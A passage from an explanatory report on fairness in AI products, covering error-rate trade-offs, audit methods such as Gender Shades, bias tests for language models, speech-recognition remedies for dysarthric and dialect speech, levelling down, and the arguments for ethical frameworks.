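FPR is the false-positive rate, $p$ the true share of minors in the group, PPV the predictive value and FNR the miss rate. With a predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2, the last two factors multiply to $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$ for both groups. The first factor is 0.25 for female users and 1 for male users, so the false-positive rate is 5% for female users and 20% for male users.

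Engineers can equalise the false-positive rates only by giving up something else. If they kept the miss rates at 20% and let the false-positive rate for women rise to 20%, the game would block 160 adult women along with the 160 girls. A block would then be correct only half the time for female users, compared with 80% of the time for male users.

The same arithmetic explains a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely defendants are to commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings can be true. In records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended.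 If predictive values and miss rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because the tool missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give a probability instead of a yes or no. Their first condition, calibration, requires a score of 30% to mean a 30% chance in both groups. Their second requires people with the same true outcome to get the same average score in both groups. In advertising, for example, women who want to see a football advertisement should score as high on average as men who do. They proved that a system can meet both conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the true rates are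 the same in both groups. A system can come close to meeting both only if it is close to one of those two cases. The proof also applies to human judgement, because it does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

For yes-or-no decisions such as the game's, the conflict also disappears if the true rates are equal or if the game never blocks an adult. In the second case, the false-positive rate is zero for both groups, even if the game still misses some minors. Otherwise, better accuracy reduces the conflict. A predictive value of 0.98 would cut the false-positive rates to 0.4% and 1.6%. Adult men would still be four times as likely to get locked out, but it would happen to far fewer of them.

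The formula takes the true rates as given, although they may be biased too. The COMPAS figures count people as reoffending when police arrest them again, so they depend partly on whom the police arrest. The formula also can't determine which measure a company should give up, because that depends on whom each kind of error harms and how badly.

### Four ways to audit a product

After choosing a measure, auditors can test a product on matched samples, which are real examples from each group that are similar in other respects. The 2020 study of five speech recognisers did this with Black and white speakers. This design shows how well a product works for real people, but it is less able to show what causes a disparity, because the groups can differ in ways the auditors did not match, such as recording quality.

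Counterfactual tests are better at isolating a cause. For example, Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, gave seven language models 12 unfinished questions, such as "Why are" and "How should", followed by the name of one of 171 social groups. Only the group's name changed, so systematic differences in the completions had to come from it. Names of peoples and ethnic groups led to the most refusals and the most toxic answers. Such a test cannot show how often real users would run into the problem. The word being changed may also suggest more than one trait, since a first name can indicate age and class as well as gender.

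Auditors of products that adapt to their users often simulate those users with automated browsers or invented accounts. This lets them control each simulated user's location, history and timing, and run thousands of searches. People still have to check the results. When Haak and Schaer collected Google's suggestions for German politicians, they had to drop the former minister Gerd Müller because most of the suggestions were about a footballer of the same name. Simulated users also lack the years of personal history that a real account has, and their behaviour is only the auditors' guess at what people do.

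Data donation avoids that guesswork by asking real people to share what a product shows them. Before the German election of 2017, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and its partners recruited volunteers to install a browser plug-in, which searched Google for parties and politicians at set times and sent back the results. They found little personalisation. Volunteers are unlikely to be typical users, however, and they differ from one another in so many ways that it is hard to explain why their results differ. An auditor who finds a disparity in donated data can use a counterfactual test to look for its cause.

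### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of commercial AI products, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), compared how accurately three companies' systems classified people as male or female from a photograph. Existing collections of faces contained few dark-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and a wide range of skin colours between them, and the portraits were public.

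A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru then grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so that a one-step rating error would seldom change a face's group. They chose skin type over race because racial categories vary between countries and cover a wide range of appearances. The scale is coarse for darker skin, since three of its six types can apply to people seen as white.

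"Gender Shades" tested systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of each group that the systems misclassified.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

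(The paper labels these rates as one minus the predictive value, but its figures fit together only if they are the share of each group misclassified.)

A company could have advertised 88% to 94% accuracy without mentioning that its product failed on a fifth to a third of darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Looking at sex and skin type separately would also have hidden the extent of the problem. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people overall, but it did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group.

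Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether image quality might explain the result, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked only at South Africa, whose portraits were of good quality and included both lighter and darker faces. The error rates for darker women there were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, so differences between countries' photographs were not the main cause. This does not prove that skin colour itself confused the systems, because face shape and hairstyle also vary between the groups, and the companies may have trained on too few women who looked like those in the African parliaments.

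The audit covered only one task, and it used easy pictures of people facing the camera. Buolamwini and Gebru expected more errors on everyday photographs. The companies' systems had only two categories, male and female, so they could not correctly classify anyone who is neither. Buolamwini and Gebru had to use the same categories, and they assigned people to them based on names, titles and appearance.

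### What changed afterwards

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. All three had released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. They also tested two companies not named in the original audit. Amazon's system misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the system from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%. Neither system made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

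The timing suggests that public criticism worked, and Microsoft and IBM mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so those products may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. The named companies might have fixed the problem anyway, since face analysis was improving generally. Because the original paper explained how to rebuild the test set, a company could also have tuned its system to those portraits without making it much better for other people. The follow-up shows that the products improved on this test, and makes it plausible that the audit was one reason.

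Researchers can't simply repeat the test on the same products today, because IBM left the face-recognition market in 2020 and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering to infer gender from faces. The closest current results are for face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. NIST tests the systems that companies choose to submit. According to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST measures false matches by comparing good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

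Face recognition systems are now very accurate overall, but their false match rates still differ widely between demographic groups. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the best system in March 2025 falsely matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000. Across the ten best systems, the false match rate was on average 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. Groups differed much less in how often a system failed to recognise the right person.

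Some of the difference may come from the photographs, because countries use different cameras and may mislabel different numbers of them. The chief scientist of a face-recognition company told the report's writers that the racial gap it finds in practice is a factor of about 1.5. The Federation of American Scientists also found that, among companies that have submitted several versions since 2018, some have greatly reduced the gaps while others have increased them. For systems that estimate age, like the one in the game, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that both errors and demographic gaps were falling among the newest entries.

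Whether the ratio between two groups' error rates matters more than the difference depends on how the system is used. If a system makes one mistake in a billion for one group and two in a billion for another, hardly anyone will notice that the rate has doubled. But errors are far more common in blurry surveillance pictures than in portraits, so a high ratio on portraits may predict a large difference on surveillance pictures.

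### What limits an audit

The smaller the gap in error rates between two groups, the more people an auditor must test to detect it. An auditor needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 30% at the usual level of statistical significance. For rates of 5% and 7%, the auditor needs about 2,200 in each group. Gender Shades had a large enough sample to detect the gaps it found, but its South African check included only 27 lighter-skinned women. All three systems classified all 27 correctly, but a system that misclassifies 10% of such women would have about a 6% chance of doing the same.

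Splitting people by several characteristics at once makes the groups smaller, so the rate for West African women over 65 is less certain than the rate for all West Africans. Dividing one uncertain rate by another adds to the uncertainty. Auditors who compare many groups will also find some gaps by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, 100 comparisons of a fair product would produce about five false alarms, so auditors need a stricter standard when they make more comparisons.

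Companies often do not know their users' race or other characteristics, so auditors have to infer them from names, places or appearance. Wrong guesses usually make bias look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a product fails for 10% of one and 30% of the other. If an auditor puts a fifth of each group in the wrong one, the measured rates will be 14% and 26%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. This assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the product's errors. If the software that guesses a person's group fails on the same blurry photographs as the product, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

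Auditors also depend on what companies let them see. Microsoft and Face++ returned only "male" or "female", without a probability, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not check whether a different threshold would have narrowed the gap. IBM did return a confidence score, but when it tested its updated system, it counted only the answers in which the system was more than 99% confident. It reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women on its own version of the test, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini found.

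Terms of service can forbid automated testing, and researchers in the United States have had to consider whether such testing might break computer-fraud law. Even with permission, an outsider usually tests a service sold to developers or a newly created account, and the company can change the product the next day. Company researchers can do much more, as OpenAI did in its study of names, but outsiders must trust the company's choice of questions and its report of the answers.

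### A test set built on consent

Checking a vision system for bias requires pictures of many kinds of people. Most image collections took their pictures from the web without permission, and many lack variety. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used software to estimate skin tones in widely used face datasets and found that none, including those built to test fairness, had a significant share of people in the darker half of a ten-tone scale.

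Sony's researchers tried to solve both problems with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom agreed to this use. Participants reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, so the researchers didn't have to guess them. Participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the payment, which was 12 times the local minimum wage for the typical participant. About 45% of the pictures come from Africa.

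The dataset also records details such as hairstyle, lighting and pose, which help researchers find the cause of a gap. Systems that check whether two pictures show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she". Xiang and colleagues traced this to hairstyles that varied more from picture to picture. A developer could therefore make the system less sensitive to hair without having to collect more pictures of women.

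Those details also helped explain a contradiction. Systems that detect people in pictures did better on darker skin in FHIBE but better on lighter skin in FACET, an older fairness dataset. For one system, the gap in FHIBE was no longer significant among pictures that showed most of the body. An auditor who used only one dataset could have reported a bias in either direction, depending on the dataset, and blamed skin tone for a problem that had more to do with how much of the body was visible.

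Xiang and colleagues also tested two older general-purpose models that link pictures with text. When asked what crime the person in a picture had committed, one model, BLIP-2, gave toxic answers more often for people with African or Asian ancestry and for people with darker skin. A picture of someone's face contains no evidence of a crime, so the model should have named none.

Asking for consent and paying people properly was expensive. Sony spent about $308,500 collecting 28,703 pictures, of which it kept just over a third, and another $450,000 or so on quality checks, legal services and the data platform. That comes to roughly $74 per published picture, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. This can be affordable for a small test set, but the largest training sets contain billions of pictures.

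FHIBE also has limits. People in its pictures usually stand near the middle and close to the camera, which is probably one reason many systems did better on FHIBE than on pictures from the web. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, but half of them have nine pictures or fewer, so the researchers compared only groups with at least ten people.

### Do bias tests measure bias?

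Language models need other kinds of tests, and researchers have long disagreed about what those tests measure. In 2020 Su Lin Blodgett and three colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. They found that the papers often defined bias vaguely and seldom explained who was harmed and why the behaviour was wrong. The papers' measurements often did not fit the problem that had motivated the research.

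The following year, Blodgett and four others examined four popular test sets of paired sentences. A pair might be "My grandmother can't use the app" and "My grandfather can't use the app", and a model counts as biased if it systematically assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version. But a model may assign a higher probability to the "grandmother" sentence only because that word is more common in its training text. Blodgett and colleagues found that many of the real pairs didn't make clear which stereotype they tested, or differed in more than the group mentioned. A low bias score on such a test could therefore be weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

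The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that many common test sets represent groups unevenly and contain traces of how annotators wrote them. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025), Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues ranked the same models with several widely used methods and got different rankings, which means a company could choose the test on which its model does best.

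Tests based on open-ended answers are closer to how people use chatbots, but their results can depend on how the answers are scored. Leidinger and Rogers counted refusals in two ways, by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by using a trained classifier. For Meta's Llama 2 with an added safety instruction, the phrase search found that the model refused 99% of the questions, while the classifier found 51%.

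One reply to these criticisms is that the proposed replacements have their own problems. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) tested a metric based on a model's judgement of whether one sentence follows from another, and did not find it superior to comparing the probabilities of sentences. Standard tests are also inexpensive and easy to repeat. If a model's score gets worse after an update, its developers have a reason to investigate, even if the score is a poor measure of harm to users. The tests can therefore serve as a warning system, but this does not justify a company citing a good score as proof of fairness.

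Using bias scores this way would require them to predict how a model behaves with real users, and the evidence that they do is weak. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared bias in word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that many language systems then used, with bias in the systems built on them. They found no correlation that held across tasks and languages.

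More recently, Sorokovikova and Eremenko (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, told chatbots to take on different social identities and gave them a standard exam covering many subjects. The identity made almost no difference to their scores. The chatbots showed more bias when they graded a user's answers, and the bias was pronounced when they advised people on what salary to ask for. An audit that used only the exam would have missed the bias most likely to cost users money.

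*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) proposes observing how models discuss a question, including how firmly they hold a position and how open they are to another's view. It tested eight freely available models on questions from three existing fairness test sets, asking them to explain their reasoning before answering and giving them no list of possible answers. The patterns were stable across the three sets, which is encouraging given the conflicting rankings elsewhere, but this does not show that the results predict behavior in ordinary use. Checking that would require comparing models' test results with their answers in real conversations, and the companies that sell the models hold most of those conversations.

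## Technical remedies and what they achieve

A company that learns from an audit that its product fails some users can change its data, its training procedure or how the product uses the model's output. Better data has the best-documented results, mostly in speech recognition.

### Collecting the missing speech

From 2008 to 2023, the largest public English collection suitable for testing speech recognisers on dysarthria held 22 hours of speech from 16 people. *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng et al., 2024) describes a much larger one, the Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois runs with funding from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A speech-language pathologist talks to each volunteer and accepts those with at least a mild impairment. Those accepted then read several hundred phrases at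 home and answer 50 to 80 questions. Staff ask them to talk as they would to their family, because people tend to speak more clearly to a computer.

The researchers first compared two versions of the speech recogniser wav2vec 2.0, one trained on 960 hours of audiobooks and the other on 151 hours of speech by people with Parkinson's disease. On new sentences from 42 other people with the disease, the word error rate (WER) was 36.3% for the audiobook version and 23.7% for the Parkinson's version. The Parkinson's version had a WER of only 5.2% on sentences that also occurred in its training recordings, because it had learned their wording. Tests that reuse training sentences can therefore greatly overstate how well a remedy works.

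*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the project's recordings. The best of 22 teams reached a word error rate (WER) of 8.1% on new speakers and new sentences, compared with 17.8% for an unmodified version of Whisper. Ten teams did no better than unmodified Whisper, so having the data did not guarantee an improvement.

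In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) a public speech recogniser on the project's recordings. They then tested it on new sentences from people whose speech it had not been trained on. To show how the gains varied with how hard each person was to recognise, they grouped people by how many errors Whisper made on their speech. The table gives the share of characters the fine-tuned recogniser got wrong.

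| Whisper's error rate | Speakers | Before fine-tuning | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The people with the worst results gained most, but their error rate was still 16 times that of the mildest group.

Training a speech recogniser further on one group's speech can also make it worse for everyone else. *Cross-Language Transfer Learning, Continuous Learning, and Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes a model fine-tuned on interviews in African American English. When the model trained on the interviews alone, its word error rate was 25.1% on the interviews and 20.8% on newspaper text read aloud. When the researchers mixed older recordings back in, the error rate was 5.6% on the newspaper text and 25.9% on the interviews.

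Microsoft tests for this side effect by checking each change to its commercial speech service on typical speech, according to the Speech Accessibility Project (2025). The project also announced that its recordings had improved the service's accuracy by 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability. The announcement gave no error rates, so it is unclear how well the service now works for these speakers.

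Google trained a classifier to recognise African American English (AAE) by its sound and used it, along with rough locations, to pick out more than 8 million anonymised voice queries from recordings it already had. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* reports that fine-tuning on these queries lowered the word error rate for AAE from 6.5% to 6.0% and left the rate for mainstream English at 5.2%. The reported 38.9% cut in the disparity is therefore a reduction of half a percentage point. The same classifier helped choose the test queries, so speakers whose AAE it fails to recognise may not have benefited.

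### Who controls the recordings

Volunteers for the Speech Accessibility Project agree to academic and commercial use of their recordings. Researchers who receive the recordings must promise not to identify anyone, and if a volunteer withdraws, they must leave that person's speech out of future experiments. Withdrawal does not undo earlier training. The project releases race, age and gender only as totals, which protects privacy but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a recogniser works equally well for Black and white volunteers. Google's earlier Project Euphonia collected a large amount of impaired speech, but Google cannot share it because the participants never agreed to sharing.

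An institution closer to the speakers can also keep ownership of the recordings. Howard University, a historically Black university, collected 600 hours of AAE with Google and kept the ownership and licensing rights. JBHE's *Howard University and Google Team Up to Improve AI Speech Recognition* reports that only researchers at historically Black institutions would have access at first, although Google could use the recordings to improve its products. The speakers in Google's voice queries had no such institution to decide how Google used their speech. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, reviewed 44 papers and found that work on giving communities control lagged behind the growing work on technical fixes.

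### Equal data, unequal results

Irish has no spoken standard, so developers cannot start with one and add the dialects later. For *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) trained speech recognisers on equal amounts of speech from the three main Irish dialects, plus five hours from non-native speakers. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for each dialect.

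| Training speech | Ulster | Connacht | Munster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours per dialect | 37.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| The same, plus 30 hours of Ulster | 31.0% | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| 46 hours per dialect | 26.3% | 23.7% | 20.0% |

Ulster speakers got the worst results every time, even when the recogniser had almost three times as much speech from Ulster as from either of the other dialects.

To find out why, the researchers removed one dialect at a time while keeping the total amount of speech about the same. When a dialect's own recordings were removed, its WER rose by 5 percentage points for Connacht, 12 for Munster and 13 for Ulster. Connacht speakers evidently benefit from recordings of the other dialects, while Ulster speakers depend more on their own. Because the same number of hours helps some groups more than others, a developer who wants equal error rates may need unequal amounts of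 data.

A better algorithm may not make up for a lack of recordings. *Pronunciation-Supervised Text-to-Speech for Irish (Gaeilge)* (2026) describes an attempt to give a synthetic voice a chosen accent. Of its 12,311 training clips, 8,451 leaned towards Munster pronunciation and only 229 towards Ulster. Further training on the Ulster clips made the voice worse without bringing it closer to an Ulster accent.

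### Changing what training minimises

Developers can also give a small group more weight in training. In the earlier example, 10% of a voice assistant's users needed it to wait an extra second and the rest needed no extra wait. Giving the two groups equal weight raises the shared extra wait $c$ from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. This cuts the small group's loss from 0.81 to 0.25 but raises the large group's from 0.01 to 0.25.

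Worst-group optimisation instead minimises the highest loss of any group, $\max_g L_g$. In practice, training repeatedly raises the weight $q_g$ of groups with high losses:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}},$$

where $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. In the example this also leads to half a second, because moving either way would raise one group's loss above 0.25.

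The two methods give different results when one group is harder to serve under any model. Suppose the small group's pauses vary so much that even the best wait leaves a loss of 1. Its loss is then $(1-c)^2+1$, where $c$ is the wait in seconds. Equal weights still set the wait at half a second, but worst-group optimisation sets it at 1 second. The longer wait lowers the small group's loss from 1.25 to 1 and raises the large group's from 0.25 to 1.

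Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, found a similar problem in multilingual speech recognisers. The usual training loss grows with the length of a recording, so Spanish, which had many long clips, got extra weight even though it was among the best-recognised languages. They compared batches of similar total length and slowed the growth of weights that were already large. The error rate for the worst-recognised language fell in all five language sets tested, by up to 47.1%, and the average error rate fell by up to 32.9%. Large models can learn different patterns for different languages, so improving accuracy for one group need not reduce it for another.

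Special training objectives do not always beat ordinary fine-tuning, however. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, compared them on conversations in 26 English accents. These are the results for the largest Whisper model they tested:

| Fine-tuning | Average WER across accents | Gap between best and worst accent |
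|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 114.0 points |
| Ordinary | 26.7% | 30.1 points |
| Worst-group only | 33.3% | 37.6 points |
| Combined objective | 24.1% | 30.8 points |

Most of the improvement came simply from training on accented speech. The combined objective, which added worst-group optimisation and two other terms to the ordinary loss, lowered the average error further for all five sizes of Whisper but narrowed the gap for only one. It narrowed the gap for both versions of Meta's SeamlessM4T, so the best method seems to depend on the model.

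### Levelling down

An assistant that can tell the two groups apart can use a separate wait time for each, but this does not always make their losses equal. If the small group's pauses vary as in the harder case, its loss stays at 1 while the large group's is 0. The engineers could then make the losses equal only by making the large group wait one second unnecessarily.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They are concerned with losses to a better-off group that do not help the worse-off group. The shared half-second wait is different because the small group can gain only if the large group loses.

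They explain that levelling down comes from looking for the most accurate model that treats groups equally. Changing decisions the model was unsure about reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to equalize the groups usually changes some decisions in each, improving results for one group and worsening them for the other. When they ran tutorial examples from two popular fairness toolkits, the gap between groups closed partly because results got worse for the better-off group. Developers who report only the gap would not notice that decline.

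In Google's work on African American English (AAE), fine-tuning on only the southern queries cut the relative gap in word error rate between AAE and mainstream English to 10.9%, compared with about 15% for fine-tuning on all the queries. But the error rate was higher for both AAE (6.1% instead of 6.0%) and mainstream English (5.5% instead of 5.2%). A developer who looked only at the gap would choose the version that was slightly less accurate for both groups.

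The philosopher Derek Parfit popularised the general objection that, if equality is good in itself, harming the better-off is in one way an improvement, even when nobody benefits. An egalitarian can accept this and reply that other values usually outweigh that improvement. A practical defence of levelling down is that a company may repair a fault sooner if it affects most customers. But the company might also drop the feature, and in the meantime more people have a worse product. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice.

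They propose instead setting a minimum standard for every group. If no group's loss may exceed 0.36 in the original example, the shared wait becomes 0.4 seconds, with a loss of 0.16 for the large group and 0.36 for the small one. Baumann discusses a stricter rule that prevents levelling down by combining equality with a baseline for each group, based on how it would fare without a fairness requirement. But if the rule kept the large group from doing any worse than its baseline, it would also forbid every shared wait above 0.1 seconds, so the small group would get no help.

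### Re-ranking the results

A company can also change what users see without changing the model. Yunhe Feng and Chirag Shah tested this on image searches for ten occupations in Google, Baidu, Yandex and the South Korean engine Naver. According to the University of Washington, Google's results for "CEO" matched the actual share of women among CEOs, but adding "United States" to the query reduced the number of women shown.

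Researchers designed three algorithms to reorder the top 200 pictures in image search results. The first shuffled the pictures at random, the second combined random shuffling with each picture's relevance score, and the third used labour statistics to make the top results match the actual workforce. All three reduced the bias where it was large, as in results for "biologist United States". Where it was smaller, as in results for "truck driver United States", only the algorithm that used labour statistics reduced it.

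A likely reason is that shuffling can only make the top results resemble the rest of the list. If women appear in 60 of the 200 pictures but only one of the first ten, a shuffle puts three in the first ten on average. If the first ten already include three, shuffling doesn't change that number on average, even when the true share of women is higher than 30%.

Shuffling image results needs no information about anyone's gender but can move poor results to the top. Using labour statistics requires software to classify the people in each picture, and there are no statistics for a query like "intelligent person". This approach also assumes that the pictures should mirror the workforce.

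Rules on a system's output can still leave many people without their benefit. Meta's settlement on housing advertisements set a target by race but allowed up to 19% of the larger advertisements to miss it. Using a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that a platform that exempted the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of all ad impressions. This shows a weakness in the settlement's terms, but it isn't evidence that Meta chose exemptions this way.

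### Why hidden stereotypes survive in chatbots

Developers can add instructions to a chatbot or image generator without retraining it. This takes little effort but can produce inaccurate results, as when Gemini depicted Nazi soldiers as racially diverse. Precise instructions can work better. For example, stating price limits in dollars nearly removed the gap between rich and poor users for most of the capable shopping agents.

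Preference tuning changes the model itself, but mainly in ways that raters reward. In the idealised formula for tuning, the odds of the model giving one answer rather than another change only if the two answers have different reward scores.

Raters give openly racist sentences low scores, so tuning makes them rare. But when a model is asked to guess the job of someone who wrote a short text, raters may score "cleaner" and "lawyer" equally because both are acceptable answers. Tuning then leaves the odds of each answer unchanged, so a model that guessed "cleaner" 70% of the time for a text in African American English and 30% of the time for the same text in mainstream English will still do so afterward.

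A rater cannot see this bias in a single answer and would have to compare answers to both versions of the text. This may help explain why Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's open statements about African Americans were much more positive than GPT-3's, while its associations with the dialect had hardly changed. Real tuning does not follow the formula exactly, since a reward model can generalise beyond the answers people rated. Even so, to find out whether the bias has gone, developers need to test the chatbot's decisions as well as what it writes about a group.

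### What happens at the next update

A newer model can serve some people worse than the one before it. Zheng and colleagues measured a word error rate of 17.8% for the second version of the large Whisper model and 22.8% for the third on the impaired speech in the 2025 competition. The two versions scored equally well on preserving meaning, but someone who needed an exact transcript would have been better off with the older one.

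How long a remedy lasts depends partly on where the company applied it. Recordings can help every later model if the company keeps using them. Fine-tuning changes only one model, so the company must repeat it when it replaces that model. A re-ranking step can remain in use after the model is replaced, but it may miss queries that nobody tested, as Google's results for "CEO United States" suggest. Larger models do not reliably solve the problem, so Mojarad and Tang recommend choosing training examples for the dialect features that cause the most errors.

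Companies can check that a new version preserves earlier gains by testing it on the groups that earlier remedies were meant to help. They need to bring in new speakers periodically, because developers who keep testing on the same ones may choose changes that work only for them. Nguyen and colleagues found that one of their competition entries had an error rate about 1.29 times as high on the hidden test as on the 41 speakers they had used to compare versions. Part of the gap probably came from differences in the mix of speech conditions.

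### What no technique decides

Someone must define the groups before any method can compare them. Most linguists divide Irish into three dialects, but one influential account grouped Connacht and Munster together as southern. A balanced collection would give Ulster a third of the recordings under the three-way division and half under the two-way division. The algorithm cannot determine which division is right, although error rates for each dialect can show which speakers would benefit from each.

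Someone also has to choose the reference point and, where measures of fairness conflict, decide which one to meet. Developers can re-rank results to show equal numbers of men and women as easily as to match the proportions in the actual workforce, and they can design a speech recogniser for equal error rates or for a minimum standard for everyone.

Finally, someone has to bear the burden of a remedy. In the shared-wait example it is the large group, under Meta's system it is the advertiser, and sometimes it is the person whom the product fails. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) describes a speaker with dysarthria who read 92 hours of text aloud at home to adapt a speech recogniser to their voice. Recording took so much effort that they needed long breaks. They then used the recogniser in an app every day and corrected its mistakes, which produced another 8.8 hours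 of training data.

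## Ethical principles and the case for them

An ethical framework is a stated set of values, with or without procedures, meant to guide how people build and use a system. Supporters of such frameworks argue roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can call a product unbiased without deciding what counts as fair.
2. Companies already decide this, often without noticing, when they set a product's defaults.
3. Competition does little to correct a poor decision.
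4. The law covers only part of the harm.
5. So companies should state what they have decided, give their reasons and let other people challenge them.

### Fairness as a choice of values

Whether Google's pictures of parliaments show too few women depends on what they are compared with, and more data about the pictures could not determine which comparison to use.

Many faults involve a value judgement that hardly anyone disputes, so a sceptic can argue that recognising them needs no philosophy. For example, the judges in Stable Diffusion's images were nearly all men, which is wrong by either reference point. A voice assistant that mishears one group twice as often as another is doing badly by any plausible standard. People start to disagree when they have to decide how to fix such faults, including how much longer other users should wait for an answer, or how many errors are too many.

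### Choosing by default

Apple chose Siri's voice before customers could object. Google decides which search suggestions to block, and OpenAI decided that DALL-E 2 should generate images of a more varied set of people. Engineers who minimise the average error also make a decision, because they weight each group by its share of the data.

This last case is also a choice, even if the engineers never thought about groups. A company that releases a product to millions of people could have tested it on different groups, and once an audit finds a disparity, the company can no longer say it didn't know. If it then leaves the product unchanged, it has decided that the disparity is acceptable or not worth fixing.

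### Why competition is a weak corrective

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker argued that prejudice is expensive, since an employer who refuses to hire good workers because of their race loses money to one who hires them. By the same logic, a company that neglects some customers leaves them to its rivals.

However, Becker's argument is about prejudice, and most bias in consumer AI has other causes. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for mainstream speakers, who supply 98% of the words, and 30% wrong for speakers of a dialect, who supply the other 2%. Halving the dialect error lowers the average error by 0.3 percentage points. Cutting the mainstream error from 5% to 4.7% lowers it by about the same amount and is probably easier. A company that competes on average accuracy therefore has little reason to work on the dialect error instead.

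The economist Joel Waldfogel described a related problem in *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007). When a product has high fixed costs, companies make it only for groups large enough to cover those costs. If adapting a speech recogniser to a dialect costs $1 million and earns $2 per speaker, the work is profitable for a dialect with 10 million speakers but not for one with 200,000. Competitors face the same costs, so speakers of the smaller dialect can't switch to a better product.

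Users also cannot see other people's results, so someone whose shopping agent recommends expensive flights has no reason to switch.

Companies sometimes fix bias without a legal order. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all released better face-analysis systems within months of the Gender Shades audit, and five large technology companies pay for the collection of impaired speech in Illinois. Bad publicity and goodwill can therefore work, but the face-analysis improvements depended on outsiders who measured the problem and published their results.

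### What the law leaves out

Discrimination law focuses on areas such as jobs, housing and credit. Even there, Meta appears to have applied a looser standard to job and credit advertisements than to housing advertisements, for which it had agreed to legal targets. Much representational harm, such as stories in which male animals far outnumber female ones, falls outside the law.

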